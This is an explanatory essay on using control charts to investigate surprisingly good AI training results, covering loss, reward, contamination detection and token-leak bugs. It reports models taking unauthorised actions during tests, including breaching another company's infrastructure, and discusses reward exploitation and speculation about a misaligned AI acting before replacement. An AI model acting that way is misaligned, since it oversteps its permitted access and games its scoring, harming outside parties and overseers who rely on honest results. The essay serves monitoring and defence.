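# Treating unexpectedly good AI training results as warning signs: what control charts can and cannot do

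## How training runs are measured and how control charts work

A control chart plots measurements from a process over time, with limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. Factories have used these charts since the 1920s to decide which changes in a process to investigate. Whether they could also flag unexpectedly good AI training results for investigation depends on what training teams measure and on the charts' assumptions about those measurements.

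### Loss, benchmarks and reward

A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to produce a final model. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

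Training lowers a number called the loss. For language models, the loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Raising $e$ to minus the loss gives the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a geometric mean of about 10% ($e^{-2.3} \approx 0.10$). The geometric mean can be far from the ordinary average. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% on one occasion and 2% on the next, the losses are 0.69 and 3.91, which average 2.30, even though the ordinary average of the two probabilities is 26%. A few confident mistakes can therefore account for most of the average loss.

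Lower loss is better. Loss on the training text fluctuates from step to step because each step uses different text, and some text is easier to predict. It can also fall because the model has memorised passages. So teams also compute held-out loss, which is loss on data the model does not train on. They can reuse the same held-out text every time, so differences between texts don't add to the scatter.

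During a run, the team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so the team can test it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers, and higher is better. Running a benchmark takes more time and computing than calculating the loss, so a run with a loss value at every step may have only a few dozen benchmark scores.

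Many models also go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program, a person or another model scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. On a coding task, the reward might be 1 if the model's code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The average reward over a batch of attempts is then the success rate.

### Common and special causes

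The physicist Walter A. Shewhart sketched the first control chart in a 1924 memorandum at Bell Telephone Laboratories and set out the method at length in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931). Every process varies, and he wanted to know which variation is worth investigating. Some variation comes from many small influences that are always present. He called these chance causes, though they are now usually called common causes. Other variation has a specific, findable origin, which he called an assignable cause and most people now call a special cause.

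The textbook chapter *Statistics for Quality* illustrates this with someone folding mailers and stuffing them into envelopes. The time per envelope varies a little, and nobody could explain each small difference. Then the person gets a text message and starts a conversation while still stuffing envelopes. The conversation is a special cause, and it raises the times beyond their usual variation.

A special cause is worth searching for, but looking for the reason behind one slow envelope on an ordinary day wastes effort, because there is no reason that one could find and remove. The Clinical Excellence Commission, a health agency in New South Wales, advises in *Statistical process control chart* that a team has to change the system itself to get a better result from a process with only common causes.

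Statisticians call a process "in control" when its variation has only common causes. Such a process is stable, but its results can be consistently bad. The Bell paper *Quality Control* (1927) describes a controlled product as one whose deviations from the average level of quality are no larger than chance can account for, so a deviation towards better quality counts as much as one towards worse.

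### The centre line and the limits

The basic chart has a centre line at the process mean and control limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a special cause.

*Statistics for Quality* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests the water resistance of its jackets, measured by the depth of water the fabric can withstand before any seeps through, so higher is better. The process mean is 2,750 mm, and the standard deviation for individual jackets is 430 mm. An operator tests four jackets every shift and plots their mean. Means of four vary less than single jackets do, with a standard deviation of $430/\sqrt{4} = 215$ mm, so limits three standard deviations from the process mean are $2750 \pm 645$, or 2,105 and 3,395 mm.

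In one version of the example, the thirteenth sample's water resistance is above the upper limit, so the jackets seem unusually good. An investigation finds that the device that seals the seams has slipped and is applying too much sealer, which keeps water out but makes the jackets less breathable. The manufacturer also cares about breathability, but this chart doesn't track it. If the manufacturer had taken the high water resistance as good news and not investigated, it would have kept shipping worse jackets.

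If the plotted values follow a normal distribution, about 99.7% of them fall within the three-standard-deviation limits while the process is in control, so roughly 3 points in 1,000 fall outside by chance. These points are false alarms, meaning signals that appear when only common causes are at work. According to the online guide *Understanding SPC Charts*, Shewhart found that most real data do not follow a normal distribution, and he defended the limits on the ground that they work in practice. He also had a weaker guarantee from Chebyshev's inequality, which says that at most one ninth (about 11%) of the values from a stable process can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, whatever their distribution. Where a real chart's false-alarm rate falls between 0.3% and 11% depends on the data.

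Narrowing a control chart's limits catches more real changes, but it also leads people to look for causes that do not exist. Even with limits at three standard deviations, a chart with 20 points from an undisturbed process has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

The usual summary of this trade-off is the average run length (ARL), the average number of points plotted before the chart signals. The ARL should be long while the process is unchanged and short once it changes. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023) report in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* that researchers mostly design charts with an ARL of 200 or 370 for an unchanged process, but they argue that the right figure depends on the consequences of false and missed alarms in each application.

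### Estimating the limits, then monitoring

Charting has two phases because the mean and standard deviation have to come from data. In Phase I, a team collects past measurements, checks them for special causes, excludes the points those causes explain, and computes the centre line and limits from the rest. In Phase II, the team keeps the limits fixed and plots new measurements as they arrive.

An exercise in *Statistics for Quality* illustrates Phase I. A company uses a newly installed instrument to measure the thickness of plastic film in 22 samples of three films each. When asked, the operators recall that they misused the instrument in samples 1 and 10, which produced one clearly wrong reading in each. The analyst drops both samples because of the operators' account and recalculates. An odd-looking value without such an explanation should usually stay because, as Zwetsloot and colleagues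 warn, removing valid data biases the estimates.

The standard way to estimate the standard deviation is to measure the variation within each small sample, where conditions had little time to change, and average those measurements. If a special cause shifted the process halfway through the past data, the standard deviation of all the data together would include that shift, and the limits would be too wide. This matters as much for good results as for bad ones. If a past improvement had a special cause that nobody looked for, and the baseline includes it as ordinary variation, later results of the same sort may no longer cross a limit.

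Phase II needs a plan for responding to a signal. In some factories the operator stops the line, while elsewhere the team only watches more closely. Zwetsloot and colleagues add a maintenance phase, since processes change over time and old limits stop describing them. *Statistics for Quality* describes a health organisation that charts its drug supplier's delivery times. The times shift downward because the supplier has switched to a more efficient delivery service. The chapter calls the switch a "desirable special cause". Once the organisation knows the reason, it computes new limits around the shorter time.

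### A defect chart with good news on it

Suppose a factory makes parts in batches of 400, an inspector checks every part, and over a long stable period 5% have been defective. The chart plots the percentage defective in each batch. If each part independently has probability $p$ of being defective, the standard deviation of the proportion in a batch of $n$ parts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.0109,$$

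or 1.09 percentage points. Three of these come to 3.27 points, so the limits are about 1.7% and 8.3%. In whole parts, a batch signals if it has 6 or fewer defects, or 34 or more.

Suppose a batch then has 4 defects, or 1%, which is 3.7 standard deviations below the centre line. If the true rate were still 5%, a batch this good or better would turn up about once in 80,000, so chance is a poor explanation. Either the process improved or the inspector missed defects. The chart can't show which, because both produce the same point.

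Quality engineers have long had instructions for handling unexpectedly good results. According to the handbook that the telephone manufacturer Western Electric used to train its staff, a change of level on a defect chart may mean that the percentage of bad product has changed or that "we are not calling the same things defective as before". The handbook told engineers to check both. Its rules for spotting unusual patterns are also the same for the upper and lower halves of the chart. In its guidance for hospitals, the Clinical Excellence Commission tells teams that find a special cause behind an improvement to find out why it happened and look for ways to make it permanent.

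Industry does not investigate good signals as readily as bad ones. The statistician Marion R. Reynolds notes that in most applications, the main purpose of charting defects is to catch an increase, and a decrease is of interest mainly when someone needs to document an improvement. Western Electric's *Shop Applications*, a later part of the same handbook, told engineers to set up shop-floor charts so that a signal always meant trouble, and considered a chart badly designed if it could signal without trouble. In studies of what a process is capable of, however, the same pages treat a point outside the limits simply as additional information. A chart for surprisingly good training results seems closer to this second use, because a signal is a reason to investigate and the investigation may well find nothing wrong.

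Whether a chart can flag unusually good results also depends on its sample size. If 5% of parts are normally defective, the lower limit is above zero only when a batch has more than 171 parts. In smaller batches the limit is zero or less, so the chart can't flag even a batch with no defects. Similarly, if a model normally answers 95% of a benchmark's 150 questions correctly, a perfect score is within the limits.

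### Favourable residuals and unexpected gains

Since loss improves downwards while reward and benchmark scores improve upwards, it helps to put them on one scale. Call the value that a team predicts for a metric at each point of a run the expected curve. It takes the place of the factory chart's flat centre line. The favourable residual is how much better a result is than the expected curve, in standard deviations:

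$$r = \frac{\text{expected} - \text{observed}}{\sigma} \ \text{ for loss}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\sigma} \ \text{ for reward and benchmarks}.$$

A positive residual always means a better result than expected. The batch with 1% defects has a residual of +3.7. In a made-up training example, the expected held-out loss at some checkpoint is 2.30, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the team measures 2.26. The residual is +4, well outside three-sigma limits, but a statistically striking gain can still be tiny in practice. Here, the typical probability of the correct token has risen only from 10.0% to 10.4%.

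An unexpected gain is a favourable residual that is large enough, or lasts long enough, to cross a chart's limit. Duration matters because some charts add up evidence over many points, so a run of modest residuals can cross the limit even when no single one would. In the jacket example, a slow upward drift starts at sample 11 but doesn't push a point over the limit until sample 18.

This arithmetic rests on two assumptions. The first is that the process mean stays where Phase I found it while only common causes are at work. A mean that moves on a regular cycle causes problems even outside training. Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017), in *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, found that a plain three-sigma rule at Twitter missed anomalies hidden inside the regular daily rise and fall of traffic. The second assumption is that points are independent, so one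 measurement's deviation doesn't help predict the next one's. Training runs violate both assumptions, and they violate the first by design because training is meant to change the mean.

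## The case for investigating a surprisingly good result

Getting around those two violations takes work, and the work is only worthwhile if a team has good reason to investigate results that are better than expected. The argument that it does rests on four premises:

1. A team can say in advance roughly what a metric should be at each point of a run.
2. When a result is much better than that, it has a special cause often enough to matter.
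3. Finding the cause costs less, on average, than ignoring it.
4. Some of the checking has to happen during training, because checking before release comes too late.

How strong these premises need to be depends on how the team responds to a signal. The team can investigate while the run continues, for example by repeating the measurement or reading some of the model's output. It can delay the next step, such as a larger run based on this one, access to new tools, or release. Or it can halt the run. Investigating takes some staff time, whereas halting leaves expensive hardware idle, so a signal strong enough to justify investigating may be far too weak to justify halting.

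### What a team can predict

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-4 in 2023, it said this was its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance. *AI 4 Introducing GPT 4* quotes the passage. OpenAI credited bug fixes and better theory. This suggests that OpenAI could predict the performance of at least one frontier run by 2023, and that it had no reliable expected curve for its earlier large runs.

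Imprecise predictions can still be useful. If a team's errors in predicting a benchmark score have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a chart with three-sigma limits will flag most unexpected gains larger than 12 points and miss most smaller ones. Loss is probably the easiest metric to predict. Reward in RL seems harder, because it depends on which strategies the model finds.

The expected curve is least reliable when a team changes its data, code and model design all at once, because the team has little past experience to predict from. New errors are also most likely in these runs, so a reliable curve would be most useful there.

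### How often a surprising gain has a special cause

Data analysts have a rule of thumb, called Twyman's law after the media researcher Tony Twyman, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. If the number of people using an online service doubles overnight, the most likely explanation is a fault in the logging, because logging faults are more common than real overnight doublings. "Usually" isn't a measured frequency here, and the law is less reliable where large real changes are common.

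The share of control chart signals that have a special cause depends on how common special causes are. Suppose a team plots 1,000 independent, normally distributed measurements and investigates any that are more than three standard deviations better than expected. Chance alone produces about 1.35 such signals. If 5 of the 1,000 measurements have a favourable special cause and the chart detects 4 of them, about three quarters of the signals have a special cause. If special causes are ten times rarer, the share drops to about 23%. Under these assumptions, chance would produce a result more than five standard deviations better than expected only about once in 3.5 million measurements, but real data often depart from the normal distribution in that range.

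The premise requires only that enough of the causes are worth knowing about, whether they are problems to fix or improvements to copy.

Some surprisingly good results turn out to be meaningless. Researchers reported that GPT-4 had achieved a perfect score on a test set of 288 questions from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *AI 17 The Litany* explains that GPT-4 graded its own answers with access to the correct ones, and that the researchers kept prompting it on questions it hadn't yet answered perfectly. With this procedure, scores approach 100% almost regardless of ability. If each new attempt at a failed question had an even chance of passing, only about one of the 288 would remain after eight rounds. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that he needed to improve his "that can't possibly be true" reflexes. Such reflexes are hard to calibrate in AI because models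 regularly achieve scores that seemed unattainable a year earlier.

### Test scores that rose too fast

The data on schools are better than the data on AI. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had cheated on standardised tests. They used Iowa Test scores from grades 3 to 7, and the cheating consisted of altering students' answer forms, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* Their detection algorithm combined unexpected fluctuations in each classroom's test scores with suspicious patterns in its students' answers. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms every year.

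*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports a trial of the algorithm in spring 2002, when over 100 classrooms took a second test. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms that the algorithm had flagged as likely cheaters. Scores held up in other classrooms that had also made large gains on the original test but that the algorithm had classified as unlikely to have cheated.

A large gain was a good reason to investigate a classroom, but it wasn't enough to conclude that the gain was forged. The answer patterns helped to tell forged gains from real ones, and the retest confirmed the difference. A training team could similarly use the chart to pick out a checkpoint, then test the model on newly written questions or read its answers.

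However, the study doesn't report the number needed to support the second premise. The 4–5% is a share of all classrooms, not of classrooms with surprising gains, and the retested classrooms weren't chosen at random. The analogy is also imperfect, because a teacher who changes answers does so on purpose and may leave a recognisable pattern, while a bug in a data pipeline may leave none that anyone has thought to look for.

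The findings about incentives probably carry over better. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating responded strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives, and NBER mentions California teachers who could earn up to $25,000 in merit pay if their schools' scores rose a lot. RL reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the designers didn't want. A surprising jump in reward therefore seems more suspicious than an equally surprising fall in held-out loss, since training doesn't adjust the model on the held-out text.

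### Why good results may get less scrutiny

A chart would add little if teams already checked good surprises as thoroughly as bad ones. Physicists have thought for decades about their own unequal treatment of results. Edge's *Blind Analysis*, a short essay, describes how people tend to trust a measurement that agrees with the prediction and search for errors in one that doesn't. As a result, they miss errors in the measurements that match their predictions.

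Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, discuss the classic suspected case, measurements of the speed of light. Four measurements made between 1930 and 1940 differed by about 17 km/s from the value found by later, far more precise experiments. A later review of those experiments speculated that the investigators looked for errors only until their result came close to the value accepted at the time.

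Klein and Roodman also examined more than 80 measurements of four quantities in particle physics, including the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each measurement with the average published before it and with the value accepted today. They used chi-squared, which adds up the squared deviations from a reference value, with each deviation in units of that measurement's stated uncertainty. If the measurements scatter around the reference value as much as their uncertainties imply, the total is roughly the number of measurements. It was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the modern value, so the measurements clustered closer to what physicists believed at the time. Klein and Roodman don't regard this as proof of bias, since experiments with the same technique can, for instance, share the same undiscovered error.

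This evidence supports charting good results less than it seems to. Physicists scrutinised *unexpected* results more, and a surprisingly good training result is unexpected. If surprise were all that mattered, such a result would already get plenty of attention.

But a surprisingly good result is also welcome, which makes people less inclined to check it. The social psychologist Robert MacCoun, who wrote an essay on the subject with the physicist Saul Perlmutter, told Stanford News (2015) that much of the problem of unreliable published findings comes from confirmation biases that favour a preferred hypothesis. A training team nearly always prefers the hypothesis that its latest change worked. I can't give a general rule for which tendency wins, but the size of the gain presumably matters. Somebody will check a loss that halves overnight because it looks absurd, but a team can accept a gain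 somewhat larger than planned as the reward for months of work. A limit fixed beforehand would probably help most in that second case.

Stopping the search for bugs once the result looks right may do more damage. Suppose a team's code contains 100 errors that make results look worse and 100 that make them look better. The team looks for bugs whenever results disappoint, so it finds 90 of the first kind and only 30 of the second. Of the 80 errors left, 70 make results look better. These numbers are invented, but any team that debugs mainly in response to bad results will end up with more errors that inflate its results than errors that lower them, even if it started with equal numbers.

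Physicists' remedy is blind analysis, in which a computer hides the true result, for example by adding a secret offset, until the analysts have decided how to analyse the data. Without blinding, small choices add up quickly. In an example from Klein and Roodman, an analysis starts with 2,500 events and applies ten selection rules in turn, each of which should keep 90% of the remaining events. If someone tunes the rules while watching the answer, and each rule then keeps just 1% too many events in the region of interest, the result is a spurious signal of about three standard deviations, enough to cross the limit on a standard control chart.

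Full blinding is impractical because engineers have to watch a large training job as it runs. Medical researchers raised a similar objection, that a blinded team might fail to step in when a trial was harming patients. MacCoun responded in the Stanford News interview by proposing a separate monitoring team that sees everything. In training, engineers could similarly watch every number while someone who hasn't seen the results sets the expected curve and the limits. At a minimum, the team can write both down before the run starts.

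### What a check costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a signal has a cause the team would act on, $L$ the cost that it avoids by acting now, and $C$ the cost of the response. Responding pays on average when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose an undetected error would waste $5 million of training. If an investigation costs $5,000 in staff time, it is worthwhile whenever the probability $p$ of such an error is above 0.1%. Holding the next step for a couple of days might cost $50,000, which would require $p$ to be above 1%. If halting the run costs $250,000 in idle hardware, $p$ must be above 5%. The same signal can therefore justify an investigation without justifying a halt, and the investigation may raise $p$ enough to justify a halt later.

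The cost of false alarms adds up, even if the threshold for investigating a single result looks very low. A team that charts 100 metrics every hour plots 2,400 points a day. With three-sigma limits and normally distributed data, about 3.2 of these will look like unexpected gains by chance. Investigating them at $5,000 each would cost about $16,000 a day, or nearly $1 million over a 60-day run. To break even, the investigations would need about a one-in-five chance of catching a $5 million error during the run. In practice, a team would chart fewer metrics and start with cheap checks, such as measuring the same checkpoint again.

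These calculations leave out two benefits. If the gain is genuine, the team learns what caused it and can use it again. And if the model has learned to exploit its scoring, $L$ may include harm to people outside the company, which is much harder to estimate than wasted computing. But some investigations will end without an answer. I think the premise holds for quick checks on a few well-chosen metrics, but I doubt it holds for a policy of halting at every signal.

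### The dispute of April 2023

The sharpest public disagreement has been about timing. In April 2023 a post proposed "checking for sudden drops in the loss function and suspending training". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind most language models), responded with "my god..". On 28 April the machine-learning researcher and teacher Jeremy Howard tried to explain the problem in a Twitter thread.

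Howard (2023) called the idea of suspending training after a sudden drop in loss "nonsensical". He argued that training only adjusts a model's parameters and inference only uses them to compute an output from new data, so neither can have any immediate effect on the world. In his view, a model can affect something only once it is deployed, meaning that people or external systems have access to it, and teams test their models before then.

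Yet in the same thread Howard wrote that if a new model had much lower loss than earlier ones, he would check its practical performance "extra carefully". He added that it might be a bug, or the model might be more capable. So he based his expectations on earlier models and thought a large departure from them was worth checking. He rejected only the premise that the checking has to happen during training. He was willing to investigate, and testing before deployment amounts to holding the release, but he objected to halting training.

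Howard's argument addresses the worry that a model might do something harmful while it trains, but not the risk of wasted computing. If a bug appears on day 3 of a 60-day run, finding it immediately instead of in the final tests saves up to 57 days of training. This is a reason to investigate promptly, and to halt only if the investigation finds something. Howard himself later saw sudden drops in loss during a training run, which *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023) describes.

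A team that keeps its checkpoints and logs can investigate a surprisingly good result later and restart from a point before any problem began. It loses the computing done since then, but not the evidence. For a short or cheap run, waiting may well be the sensible choice.

### When training can affect other systems

Howard's claim that training has no immediate effect on the world still holds for ordinary pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict stored text. The training code uses the model's predictions to calculate the loss, and no program executes them.

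In RL with tools, by contrast, the model writes a command, a program executes it, and the model sees the result and writes another. The scoring program assigns a reward only after a series of these actions, so training can't happen without them. If the training environment has a route to the internet, or a barrier that the model can get around, a command can reach someone else's computers long before the model is released. Such a model is already deployed by Howard's own definition, since it has access to external systems.

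Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions during tests, in one case breaching another company's infrastructure, and that both companies then paused some training. Both companies named their RL environments as a source of the problem. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, described the behaviour it observed as score-seeking rather than part of a longer-term scheme.

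These incidents happened during testing, not training. But RL training gives a model the same kind of access to tools, so the objection that a model can't affect anything before deployment no longer holds in general. It's much less clear that a control chart would have given any warning. The monitoring tools the companies introduced afterwards look for worrying actions, not surprising rewards. A model that gets a higher score by leaving its environment might cause a visible jump in reward, or it might leave too rarely to move the average.

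In RL, giving the model tools also strengthens the case for cutting off its network access or halting the run before investigating, because the model would otherwise keep acting during the investigation. In pretraining, a team can investigate while the run continues, and the main risk is wasted computing. Nolan describes an intermediate arrangement at OpenAI, where an alert triggers an automatic pause if staff can't resolve it within 30 minutes.

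### Halting at a fixed threshold

A much stricter proposal would halt runs whether or not the result surprised anyone. The LessWrong forum user bmc suggested that developers announce all large training runs, along with their final loss on a standard task and dataset. Any run would have to halt as soon as it beat the best announced loss by more than 5%. A run that started from an existing model would have to halt earlier, when it matched the best announced loss. Only runs that began with random parameters could beat that loss, in the hope that a random start would also randomise any unwanted goals.

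The rule was meant to expose dangerous behaviour early. If an AI system had goals that conflict with people's, and expected developers to replace it soon with a more capable system that has different goals, it would have a reason to act immediately, even with a small chance of success. A failed attempt would give people a clear warning. This argument depends on speculation about how such a system would reason, and bmc presents the rule as a last alarm in case other methods fail, not as a way of making AI systems safe. Limiting step size could also have a simpler benefit, because tests of the previous model would be better evidence about the next one if the two were similar.

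The rule can be triggered by progress that a team predicted, whereas a control chart flags departures from the prediction. Suppose the best announced loss is 2.00, so that runs must halt below 1.90, and that the standard deviation around a team's expected curve is 0.01. A team with a large new cluster expects to reach 1.88 and would reach 1.89 if the run finished, which is one standard deviation worse than expected. The rule halts this run even though nothing surprising has happened. Another team expects 1.98 and measures 1.93. That result is five standard deviations better than expected and badly needs an explanation, but the run continues under the rule because the loss is only 3.5% better than the record.

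A fixed percentage improvement also gets harder to achieve as models improve, because text is never fully predictable and no model can remove all of the loss. If this floor were 1.70 on the standard dataset, a 5% improvement from 2.00 to 1.90 would remove a third of the removable loss. From a record of 1.80, another 5% would remove 0.09 of the remaining 0.10. Once the record was below about 1.79, no honest run could trigger the rule.

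Dishonest or mistaken records would also let teams take larger steps than the rule intends. Suppose a team announces a loss of 1.90 because the standard dataset had leaked into its training data, while the best genuine result is still 2.00. The next team may then continue to 1.805 before it has to halt, almost 10% below the genuine record. To keep the steps small, someone would need to investigate surprisingly good results before accepting them as records.

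## Gains that come from errors, leaked data or exploited rewards

An investigation goes much faster if the team knows what usually causes false gains and how they look. Most come from memorised training examples, mistakes that give the model information it shouldn't have, test questions in the training data, or loopholes in the scoring. Two of these causes can produce the same jump on a chart, but a second measurement will usually tell them apart. Some false gains would cross any sensible control limit, while others would barely move the metric that a team is likely to chart.

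### Memorised training examples

In 2023, Jeremy Howard saw sudden drops in loss while fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. He and Jonathan Whitaker were using multiple-choice science questions for a competition, and they made three passes over the data. The training loss fell from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first pass, and from 0.5 to below 0.2 at the end of the second. It hardly improved within the second and third passes.

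Howard and Whitaker write in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* that every similar curve they had seen before came from a bug. For example, it is easy to accidentally let the model keep learning while the program measures held-out loss, which makes the model suddenly seem much better afterwards. They first suspected the software library that ran their training. Other people had seen the same steps in their curves, but they all used that library too, which seemed to confirm the suspicion. Then someone reported the steps from a training program he had written himself, so the library was no longer a plausible cause.

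The remaining hypothesis was that the model memorised questions after seeing them once. This was surprising because neural networks normally need many passes to learn a particular example. Howard and Whitaker tested it by varying the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the parameters. In each of two passes, they raised the learning rate over the first 10% of the data and then gradually lowered it. They kept the questions in the same order, so each question came at the same point in both passes. If the model was memorising individual questions, it should have best remembered those it first trained on at a high learning rate.

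The second pass fitted this prediction. The loss plunged near the end of the first 10%, when the model returned to questions it had first trained on at a high learning rate. It didn't drop at the start, when the model was repeating questions from the low-rate period. Towards the end of the pass, the training loss rose, which neither of them could remember seeing before with a reasonable learning rate. The model had first trained on those questions after the rate had come back down. A calculation error could easily produce a step at the boundary between passes, but it is hard to think of one that would also reproduce the shape of the learning-rate schedule.

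Held-out loss rose while training loss plunged. The model had become very confident because it recognised the training questions, and it was just as confident about questions it had never seen. Suppose a model picks the right one of five answers 70% of the time, gives its pick a probability of 70%, and splits the rest evenly. Its average loss is 1.03. If it raises the probability of its pick to 98% without becoming more accurate, the loss rises to 1.60. If its accuracy also improves to 75%, the loss is 1.34, which is still higher than before. In a later run with three passes, held-out accuracy kept improving while held-out loss rose. The rise in held-out loss therefore shows that the fall in training loss greatly overstated what the model had learned, but it doesn't prove that the model had become less useful.

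A chart of training loss would signal at every boundary in a run like this. After one run, the team could build the steps into the expected curve. A similar step in a run that uses each text only once would deserve more attention, because it might mean that someone has unknowingly added duplicated text. Charting held-out loss avoids most of these signals if the training data contains no copies of the held-out text.

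### Information about later tokens

A language model is supposed to predict each token from the tokens before it. But training processes a whole stretch of text at once, so a mistake in the design or code can let information about later tokens reach earlier positions. The model then learns to use that information in its predictions.

This can happen in mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, which saves computation. A component called the router scores how well each token suits each expert. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes the most common rule, token choice, which sends each token to the experts that suit it best according to these scores. Without a further mechanism, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others hardly learn. Expert choice avoids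 this by having each expert take a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens from a chunk of text, so that every expert gets the same amount of work.

The flaw is that tokens now compete for places with each expert. If a later token scores higher, it takes an earlier token's place, so the earlier token's route through the model depends on later text. Training strengthens any routing pattern that lowers the loss, including one that encodes the next token.

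Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the routes could carry. If a layer has $N$ experts, each token uses $K$ of them on average, and $R = K/N$, the maximum leak per token in one layer is more than

$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R} \ \text{ bits}.$$

With 16 experts and 2 per token, $R$ is 0.125 and the expression comes to $2 \log_2 7 \approx 5.6$ bits. Nine such layers could in principle carry more than 50 bits per token through their routes, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this capacity a model learns to use.

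The team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using several chunk sizes. When the experts chose from chunks of 512 tokens, a quarter of a training sequence, the loss was abnormally low, about 10% below the loss with chunks of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. The team then shuffled the tokens before dividing them into chunks, so that each token mostly competed with unrelated text, and the drop disappeared. Shuffling doesn't change the training data or the size of the model, so the gain must have depended on competition between neighbouring tokens. The experiment measured the drop relative to the larger chunks, so they may still leak a little.

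A 10% fall in loss is very large for a change in routing. The balancing method that Wang and colleagues propose in the same paper, which doesn't leak, lowers held-out loss by about 0.3% compared with the conventional method. With the made-up figures used earlier (an expected loss of 2.30 and a standard deviation of 0.01), a 10% fall is a favourable residual of 23, which would be obvious without a chart. A leak that the model used only slightly might lower the loss by 0.3%, a residual of 0.7. That would look like a modest real improvement, and a three-sigma limit on single points would miss it.

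Held-out loss doesn't expose the leak, because the program normally processes held-out text the same way, so later tokens leak there too. The leak becomes visible when the model generates text one token at a time. The later tokens don't exist yet, so the model loses information it had learned to rely on and writes worse than its loss would suggest. A more direct check is to change the last token of a text and recompute the predictions at earlier positions, which should stay the same apart from rounding errors. This takes seconds and also catches leaks with other causes, such as a fault in the code meant to hide later tokens.

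Wang and colleagues avoid the leak by adjusting the routing based only on how busy each expert was in earlier batches, which can't reveal anything about the current text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in its model DeepSeek-V3, according to *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025). Token choice, which also doesn't create this competition, remains the dominant approach, so *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) leaves expert choice out of its comparisons. This leak is therefore easy to avoid now, but a new way of routing or grouping tokens could reintroduce it, and teams have the least idea of what the loss should be when a design is new.

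### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of internet text, which often include benchmark questions and their answers. A team can search its data for copies, but a search for exact wording misses paraphrases, and outsiders usually can't search the data at all. Another approach is to work out what a model should score on a benchmark, given its results elsewhere.

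*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) checks whether a model's score on a suspect benchmark is higher than its score on a similar reference benchmark would predict. It first tests 20 reference models on both benchmarks and fits a smooth curve that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the usual score on the suspect one. The curve corrects for the fact that one benchmark may be harder. It then tests the model under investigation and reads its expected score off the curve. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the suspect one, but it actually scores 72%, an excess of 35 percentage points.

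To test whether chance could explain the excess, they repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the reference models and questions. In the illustration this gives a probability of 0.01%. If errors were normally distributed, that would correspond to a favourable residual of about 3.7 standard deviations. The logic is much the same as a control chart's, except that the expected value comes from other models rather than from earlier points in the run.

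Comparing the score against different reference benchmarks also shows how shallow the gain is. If the score falls when someone rewords the questions, the model has memorised their exact wording. If the score holds up after rewording but falls on new questions of the same kind, the model has learned those particular questions rather than the skill. A gap between two established benchmarks for the same skill is the mildest sign and the hardest to interpret, since benchmarks can differ for legitimate reasons.

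Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. It detected 89% of the models that should have failed on rewording and 98% of those that should have failed on new questions. The best earlier methods detected 85% and 71%, even though the researchers had tuned most of them on questions known to be clean, which a real investigator wouldn't have. The researchers also found high levels of contamination in several well-known public models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, and in the top three models on a popular public leaderboard.

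The method only finds models that stand out from the others. If the reference models have seen the test questions too, their scores raise the curve and the excess shrinks. Something like this seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks from public code projects. A model receives a description of a problem and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem description, so a comparison among them might have found nothing unusual.

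OpenAI first noticed the problem in particular tasks, not in a high overall score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a specific option name that wasn't in the task description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the option from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). On a chart of the overall score, a gain of that size would have looked like slow, unremarkable progress.

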